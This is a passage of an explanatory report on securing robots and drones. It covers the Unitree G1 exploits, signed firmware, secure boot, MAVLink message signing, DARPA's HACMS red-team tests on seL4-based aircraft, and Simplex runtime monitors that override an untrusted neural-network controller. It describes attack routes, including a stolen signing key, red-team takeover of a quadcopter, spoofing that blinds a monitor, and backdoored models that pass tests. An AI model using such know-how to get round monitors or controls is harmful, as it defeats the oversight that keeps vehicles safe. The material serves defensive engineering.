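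The two attacks on Unitree robots also differ in how easily the company could stop a worm. A UniPwn worm would need only the published key, so Unitree would have to update every robot to stop it. UniBLEed needed a new key for each robot it attacked, and Unitree stopped attackers from getting those keys by changing one cloud service.

### Signing an update

Encrypting an update does not prove who made it. The robot needs the key to decrypt the file, so the key is stored on the robot, and someone who extracts it may be able to encrypt an altered file. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes this kind of weakness in all the robots Unitree was selling in February 2026. An attacker could obtain the key material, alter an update and have the robot trust it. At that time, no one had publicly documented a way to install such an update without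 the owner's knowledge.

A digital signature avoids the problem by using two related keys. The maker runs the firmware through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, or fingerprint. The maker then signs the fingerprint with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with a public key, which cannot produce new signatures. In RSA, a common method, the two calculations are

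*s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n* and *h* = *s*ᵉ mod *n*

where *h* is the fingerprint, *s* the signature, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The maker publishes *n* and *e* but keeps *d* secret. In a toy version with *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a fingerprint of 5 gets the signature 14, because 5⁷ is 78,125, which leaves 14 when divided by 33. The robot calculates 14³, or 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature matches. Altered firmware would have a different fingerprint, and an attacker would need *d* to sign it. Anyone can work out *d* from 33, which is 3 × 11, but a real *n* has more than 600 digits and nobody knows a practical way to factor it with today's computers.

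The private key should stay on a computer or device without a network connection. Staff sign each finished version there and copy only the signed file to the update server. An intruder who takes over the server can then delete or delay updates but can't create one that the vehicles will accept. Securing the connection to the server does not achieve this, because in a breach like the one at 1001 the false content comes from the real server.

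Offline signing can fail if an intruder alters the source code or the computer that builds the firmware, because the staff may then sign the malicious version themselves. If two unconnected computers build the firmware from the same reviewed code, comparing the fingerprints of the two builds would expose tampering on one of the computers, but not a malicious change that the reviewers missed.

### Secure boot and protection against rollback

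An intruder with root access may be able to change the software after its signature is checked at installation. Secure boot therefore repeats the check every time the vehicle starts. A small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip checks the next program's signature before running it. That program checks the operating system, which can then check the flight or walking software. If any check fails, the vehicle either does not start or loads a stored safe version.

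This would remove many of an intruder's changes at the next restart, but it does not repair the flaw that let him in. A robot that restarts beside an infected neighbour could catch the same worm again within minutes.

Secure boot also usually covers only the maker's software, not the owner's settings and programs. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) records a flaw in the Go2 that lets anyone on its network store a program on the robot without logging in and link it to a button on the controller. The program runs as root when the operator presses the button, and the link survives a restart. A robot that owners are meant to program can't reject every program its maker hasn't signed, but it could run the owners' programs without root access.

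An old version of the firmware still has a valid signature, so an attacker may be able to install it and then use a flaw that the maker has since fixed. To prevent this rollback, the vehicle keeps a minimum version number in memory that ordinary software can't reset, and rejects anything older. Even if 1.5.5.0 fixes UniBLEed, a G1 running it would remain exposed if it also accepted 1.5.2. But the minimum also stops owners from going back when a new version makes the robot fall over, so a maker may prefer to raise it only after a serious security fix.

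### Staged release

Makers can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few vehicles first. In a fleet of 10,000, 100 vehicles might get it on the first day. If the update disables 5 percent of the vehicles that install it, the chance of at least one failure among the 100 is 99.4 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and the maker can stop with about five vehicles disabled instead of 500. With 1001, the group could have sent each version to a few of its 400 centres first.

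Malicious code that waits for a date or a radio signal would pass this test, just as a backdoored vision model passes tests on ordinary pictures. A cautious release also leaves most of the fleet exposed to a publicly known flaw. A maker might reasonably take a week to release a new walking style but only hours to release a fix for a spreading worm.

### Separate keys and checked input

If every robot has its own key, someone who takes one apart learns how to enter only that robot. UniPwn shows what happens when robots share a key. UniBLEed shows that separate keys also need a service that gives each one only to the right owner. A flaw in Shark robot vacuums, reported by Modern Robotics, shows that the service must also limit each robot's credentials to that robot. Each vacuum had its own certificate to identify it to the manufacturer's cloud service, but the service let anyone with one vacuum's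 certificate send commands to others in the same region. The manufacturer has since fixed this on its servers.

Several DJI drone models also have a file service with the same built-in login, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026). Someone with access to a drone's internal network or USB port could log in and fill the storage, which might stop the drone from installing later firmware, including security fixes.

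Input checks would have blocked UniPwn at a later point. Software can reject network names that are too long and pass accepted names to the system strictly as data, never as commands to run. AHA! notes that even with proper authentication, any authorised user could have used this flaw to become root. There was also little reason to give the software that reads a Wi-Fi password control over the whole robot.

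### Authenticating commands

Protecting a drone's firmware does not stop the drone from accepting commands from unauthorized people. NVD's *CVE-2026-78306* describes DJI drones that let anyone within Bluetooth range change their Wi-Fi settings without authentication. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, has a control page that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi can open without logging in. According to Modern Robotics, an intruder could watch through its cameras and steer it, and INCIBE had reported no fix.

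Version 2 of the MAVLink protocol lets the sender sign each message. The ground station and the drone share a secret key, and the sender calculates

*tag* = the first 48 bits of *H*(*k*, *m*, *t*)

where *H* is a hash function, *k* the key, *m* the message and *t* a timestamp. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. It also discards any message whose timestamp is not later than the last one on the same link, so an attacker cannot record a genuine order to land and replay it the next day. A random tag has one chance in about 280 trillion of being right. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would need roughly 9,000 years to make that many attempts.

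The signature does not encrypt the message or keep the link working under jamming. Both ends also hold the same secret key, whereas updates use a key pair. If a whole fleet shares one key, capturing a single drone may let the enemy command the rest.

More drones support signing than use it, though there seems to be no public count of either. ArduPilot has supported it for years, but it is off until the owner sets a key. Roche's slides listed it among the features of PX4 1.18, so drones with earlier standard releases presumably lack it. An owner who turns it on must put the key into every ground station and companion computer that sends commands, and replace the key if one of those devices goes missing. Hobbyists may find this too much trouble.

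The table shows how these defences apply to the three cases. For the 1001 breach, it covers the actual shutdown and the tampering that might have happened.

| Defence | 1001 breach | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates with an offline key | Blocks altered firmware, not the shutdown | No effect, because the attack does not use updates | No effect, for the same reason |
| Secure boot | No effect on the shutdown | Can undo changes to system software at restart | Can undo changes to system software at restart |
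| Rollback protection | No effect on the shutdown | Keeps a repaired robot repaired | Keeps a repaired robot repaired |
| Staged release | Limits altered firmware to a few centres | No effect | No effect |
| Separate keys, given only to owners | Unknown, because the way in is not public | Stops strangers who know only the published key | Stops strangers who hold no earlier key |
| Input checks | Unknown, for the same reason | Stops the attack | Stops the attack |

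Signed updates, secure boot, rollback protection and staged release would not have prevented the 1001 shutdown. A spare server, or terminals that could keep installing a stored, signed version, would have shortened it.

### What a stolen signing key would permit

With the maker's private key, an attacker could sign malicious firmware that every vehicle would accept and that secure boot would start. Rollback protection might even help the attacker, because if the malicious version has the highest number the vehicle can store, the vehicle will reject the maker's fix as out of date.

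The attacker would still have to deliver the firmware by breaking into the update server, gaining physical access to the vehicle or exploiting a flaw like those in the G1. If he used the maker's own release system, a staged release might expose a crude attack early. Separate command keys would still protect the radio link of any vehicle that had not yet installed his firmware.

A manufacturer can make theft harder by requiring two signatures, each made with a key that a different person holds in a different place. Two keys on the same office network would add much less protection, because one intruder might steal both.

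If the signing key is stolen, the maker has to replace it on every vehicle. This is only safe if the vehicles already trust a second key, which the maker keeps offline and uses only to approve new signing keys. Vehicles that are switched off or out of contact will continue to trust the stolen key until they receive the update.

Signatures also don't protect an owner from the maker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sends data from its sensors and services to two remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network. Having no internet connection would prevent the robot from sending this data, but also from downloading security fixes.

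## An unmanned helicopter built to withstand intrusion

Both attacks on the Unitree robots exploited programming errors, and a correctly signed update can contain the same errors. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to remove such errors from the critical software of several vehicles, and hired professional attackers to test the result.

The programme's two aircraft were a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself but usually carries a safety pilot. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that this red team first had six weeks of access to the original vehicles, their documents and their source code. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. *Formally Verified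 Software in the Real World* (2018), an article by developers of the system described below, reports that the team also gained enough access to the helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere they liked. Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

### Proof instead of testing

A tester runs a program on some of its possible inputs. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover all of them.

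Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for incoming messages, each of which states its length, *n*, as a 32-bit number. There are about 4.3 billion possible lengths, so a tester who sends 1,000 ordinary messages may never try one that is too long. If the program copies a message only when *n* is at most 64, a proof that no message can overwrite the neighbouring memory needs just two cases. When *n* is 64 or less, the program writes to positions 0 to *n* − 1, which are all inside the reserved space. When *n* is larger, it writes nothing.

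Proofs about real programs are far too long for people to check reliably, so a program called a proof assistant checks every step. The developers also have to write a specification, a precise statement of what the program may do. The program is correct if

behaviours of the program ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

which means that the program never does anything outside the specification. The proof covers only what the specification mentions. The 64-byte program would accept a 20-byte message with a false position in it, and the proof would still hold.

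Methods that take less work give weaker guarantees. HACMS programmers wrote much of the flight code in Ivory, a language whose compiler rejects programs that could misuse memory. This rules out overflows without anyone writing a proof, but it doesn't guarantee that the code flies the aircraft correctly.

### How seL4 confines a component

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has unrestricted control of the computer. An error in the kernel can undo every other protection, so HACMS used seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code that its developers had already verified.

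Software on seL4 runs as separate components, each with its own memory and a set of capabilities. A capability lets its holder use one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, in specified ways. A component cannot access an object without a capability for it. If component A holds only the right to send messages to component B, A can change only two things outside itself: B's message buffer and whether B is waiting or running.

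The developers proved that no component can gain more rights than the original configuration allows or alter data it has no right to alter. They also proved that, under stricter settings, a component cannot learn another's secrets, except perhaps by measuring how long operations take.

The quadcopter's mission computer handled communication with the ground. Its camera software ran on an ordinary copy of Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 treated as one component. A separate component held the cryptographic keys and checked incoming commands, and only this component could pass commands towards the flight computer. An intruder in the camera software could send false data about what the camera saw, but could not read the keys or issue flight commands. An intruder in the radio software could block or garble messages, but could not produce one that passed the check.

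A running system of this size has tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, and one configuration error could open a path between components. The developers therefore describe the components and their connections at a higher level, and a tool generates the detailed configuration and a proof that it matches the description.

### Rebuilding the helicopter

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved the existing mission software, about 87,000 lines of code, into a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them divide the software into isolated parts and rewrite the critical ones. The camera controls and the data recorder stayed largely unchanged, each running in its own Linux virtual machine.

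A new component enforced NATO's rules on which ground station may give which orders. A station with level 3 authority, for example, may aim the camera but not steer the aircraft. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the air team's final report, describes how the team used a model of the software to prove that a navigation command gets through only at level 4. The model assumes, among other things, that the software's tasks do not interrupt one another and that components pack and unpack messages correctly.

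The flight control computer, which moves the helicopter's controls, kept a commercial operating system instead of running seL4. Boeing left its innermost control loop in place and rewrote the parts that an attacker would reach first.

### The red team returns

The red team got another six weeks after each round of rebuilding. The table leaves out the third round.

| Target | What the attackers had | Result |
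|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Source code and documents | Took over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed or diverted the helicopter |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, first phase | Source code, documents and radio access | Found no way in |
| Both rebuilt aircraft, second phase | The same, plus full control of a Linux partition on board | Could wreck the software in that partition, but could not get out of it or disturb the flight |

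The attackers' failure over six weeks doesn't prove that no attack exists, but few commercial products face attackers who have the source code and start with full control of part of the machine. The rules excluded tampering with the hardware, and the programme did not claim to prevent jamming.

A demonstration with the quadcopter in April 2017 compared the two designs. On an unverified version with a security flaw, an attacker who had entered the camera's virtual machine replaced the cryptographic keys, locked out the operator and landed the drone in "hostile" territory. On the secure version, the same attacker saw only blank memory. He then crashed the virtual machine by overloading it, but the drone still responded to the commands of its operator, who restarted the camera software by radio within seconds.

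The helicopter's final demonstration took place in Arizona on 9 February 2017. DARPA describes the red team trying and failing to hack the Little Bird with two test pilots aboard. Rockwell Collins instead describes two attacks prepared in advance. In the first, a compromised maintenance device plugged into the data recorder's USB socket released a virus that repeatedly sent the camera a command to fold away. This attack worked on the original software, but on the rebuilt helicopter the virus could not leave the recorder's partition. The second attack tested a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross.

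The flight showed that the rebuilt software could fly a real helicopter while containing two known attacks. The six-week exercises are better evidence of how the software handles attacks the designers did not foresee.

### What the proofs cover

When Klein (2009) and colleagues first announced the verification of seL4, they still had to assume that the compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor, made no mistakes. Later work removed that assumption for some ARM processors by checking the finished instructions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

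- about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct
- the hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly
- devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly

The last assumption matters on a drone, where a camera or network card may have such access. A malicious driver could use the device to overwrite the kernel, bypassing its checks. Some processors have a unit that restricts these devices, but the developers had not yet included it in the proofs for the ARM and Intel versions produced under HACMS.

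The proof had a larger gap on the helicopter itself, which used an Intel processor. In 2017, Rockwell Collins reported that the proof for the 64-bit Intel version still had open assumptions between the design and the code, and the 2018 article lists finished code-level proofs only for ARM. DARPA says the attackers in the Little Bird were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition, but the proof for that machine was incomplete. The design still made an escape unlikely, and the red team found none.

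The air team proved some properties of the quadcopter's software as a whole, according to Fisher and colleagues. It never misuses memory, it drops any message that is malformed or fails authentication, and it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. But no overall proof connected the kernel to the security of a complete aircraft, and the kernel's developers acknowledge that this step remains informal. The chip in the quadcopter's flight computer could not isolate one piece of software from another, so the quadcopter's safety depended on the code working correctly.

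Errors can persist in the parts of a system that a proof does not cover. Fisher and colleagues cite a test of C compilers that found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part its developers had not verified and in their model of the hardware. The test found errors in the middle part of every other compiler, but CompCert's verified middle part had none of them.

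### A correct autopilot with a false position

Suppose that developers prove that an autopilot always keeps its estimated position within 1 metre of the planned route. In symbols, if *r* is the right position on the route and *p̂* the estimate,

|*p̂* − *r*| ≤ 1

A spoofer then shifts the estimate 50 metres to the east. The autopilot corrects for this exactly as its specification requires, so the theorem remains true while the drone flies between 49 and 51 metres west of its route. What the owner cares about is the true position *p*, and the most that follows from the proof is

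|*p* − *r*| ≤ |*p* − *p̂*| + 1

Verifying the software does not limit |*p* − *p̂*|, the error in the estimate, which depends on the sensors and the defences against spoofing.

The Little Bird's software must determine whether the helicopter is on the ground, because it moves the controls more gently there. In Boeing's simulator, the helicopter lost control when the software wrongly concluded in mid-air that it had landed. The team built a version of this calculation that withstood a simulated attack on its arithmetic, but tested it only in simulation because a mistake near the ground could have been fatal. Even this version would reach the wrong conclusion if every sensor it used falsely indicated a landing.

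### What verification costs and who uses it

Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years. Proving it correct took 11 more, and the team spent another nine on better tools and methods. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for each line of the kernel. At the same effort per line of code, a proof of the Little Bird's original mission software would have taken about 96 person-years. Larger programs may be even harder to verify, so HACMS proved the kernel correct and protected most of the rest with isolation and safer languages.

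Others can use the kernel without repeating the work, although moving it to a new type of processor takes a lot of effort. The ARM and Intel versions differ in about half their code, and the team had to revise nearly all the existing specifications and proofs. The helicopter also needed a new processor board, because the old one lacked the features for virtual machines. The loss of speed was small. A standard message between components took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 in a similar unverified kernel, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

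DARPA says it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but gives no test results for them. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, says the programme's success led to a clause in a US defence law directing the Pentagon to study such methods. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal the quadcopter, and they failed. The published summaries leave out how many skilled people tried and for how long, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

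The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists several commercial products built on the kernel, including a voice system for air traffic controllers and an operating system for connected devices. It lists the quadcopter and the Little Bird as technical demonstrations. The list is incomplete because some users keep their work secret, but it gives little sign that makers of ordinary drones have adopted seL4. A later DARPA programme, PROVERS, addresses one obstacle to adoption by funding tools that let ordinary software engineers maintain proofs as their code changes.

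### A checked monitor beside an unchecked controller

Proof works best on small programs with clear specifications. The behaviour of a neural network that flies a drone depends on a vast number of learned weights, and nobody can write down exactly what the network should do in every situation. Runtime assurance avoids this problem by checking what the drone is about to do instead of how the network decided on it.

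The best-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. It has an unverified advanced controller, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. The advanced controller flies the vehicle as long as the fallback could still take over and keep it safe. The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still do so, because it is too late once the drone has crossed a boundary.

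This monitor works without determining whether an attack is under way, unlike the statistical monitors that look for abnormal sensor readings. It reacts the same way to a hacked controller, a badly trained one and a backdoor.

Take a drone that a neural network is flying towards a geofence. The monitor must hand over when the distance to the fence falls to

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* + *e*

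Here *v* is the drone's speed towards the fence, and *t* is the longest time from one check until the brakes take effect after the next check. The network might accelerate the drone at up to *a* during that time, the fallback can brake at *b*, and *e* is the largest error in the measured distance. The first two terms add up to the distance the drone could cover before braking, and the third is its stopping distance from the higher speed.

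If *v* is 20 metres a second, *t* is half a second, *a* and *b* are both 4 metres per second squared and *e* is 5 metres, then *d* is 10 + 0.5 + 60.5 + 5, or 76 metres. At 10 metres a second, *d* is 28.5 metres. If the drone is more than *d* from the fence at one check, it will still have room to stop after the next, even if the network takes the worst possible action in between. The same argument applies at every check, so the drone never crosses the fence.

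This short proof covers a few lines of code, but it depends on physical assumptions. A strong tailwind could reduce the braking to less than 4 metres per second squared. The network must also be unable to alter the monitor or send its own commands to the motors. Isolation on a kernel like seL4 can prevent both.

The monitor is cautious, so it may intervene when it doesn't need to. In a field 200 metres wide, a drone crossing at 20 metres a second would have to hand over control after 124 metres, even if the network was about to turn it. A less cautious monitor would intervene less often but could no longer guarantee the result. The fallback also has to suit the vehicle, since a quadcopter can stop and hover but an aeroplane needs room to circle.

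### The geofence on the Little Bird

The second attack in February 2017 tested this arrangement in flight, with old camera software as the untrusted controller instead of a neural network. The fence was a rectangle on the map with no height limit. The helicopter's software rejected any uploaded route that crossed the fence, but the helicopter also had a mode in which it circled whatever point the camera was aimed at. That mode had no stored route to check, so a monitor compared the helicopter's current position and velocity with the fence.

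Boeing had altered the camera software, as a dishonest supplier might, to report that the camera was pointed at a mountain just outside the fence. The helicopter headed there until the monitor overrode the camera software and made the aircraft hold its position inside the fence. The operator then ordered it home.

The demonstration used one false target and one fence, with no series of trials at different speeds or in different winds. It is good evidence that the handover works on a full-sized aircraft, but it can't show how often the handover would fail.

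### When the monitor and the controller share a sensor

In that test, the false information was about the camera's target, and the helicopter's own position data remained accurate. If a spoofer falsifies the position data, the monitor and the controller can both be wrong in the same way, which is a common-mode failure inside a single vehicle.

The slow drift described in the first section left a drone's position estimate 48 metres from its true position after 100 seconds. If the drone in the geofence example is 48 metres closer to the fence than it calculates, the 5-metre allowance for error is too small, and the drone could stop as much as 43 metres outside. The monitor would record no violation. The fallback would then hold position using the false estimate, so a spoofer who kept shifting that estimate could push the drone further out.

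An attacker can also shift the estimate towards the fence. The monitor then stops a drone that is well inside the permitted area, which is safe but ends the mission.

One remedy is to measure the distance to the fence in two independent ways, for example with satellite positions and an anchor such as a surveyed radio beacon, and to act on the smaller result. If at least one measurement is accurate to within *e*, the smaller one is never more than *e* above the true distance, so braking starts in time. An attacker would have to falsify both measurements to get the drone across the fence, but could stop the drone by falsifying only one. Ordinary faults will also cause more handovers.

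After a handover, the fallback still has to select which position estimate to use. It could avoid this choice by landing with a downward rangefinder and inertial sensors, if the ground below is suitable.

The choice of sensor also depends on the danger the monitor must prevent. A monitor that used only a depth camera could stop a drone short of an obstacle even when the drone's satellite position was false, but it could not enforce a geofence, because a geofence is set by map coordinates and a depth camera measures only the distance to nearby objects.
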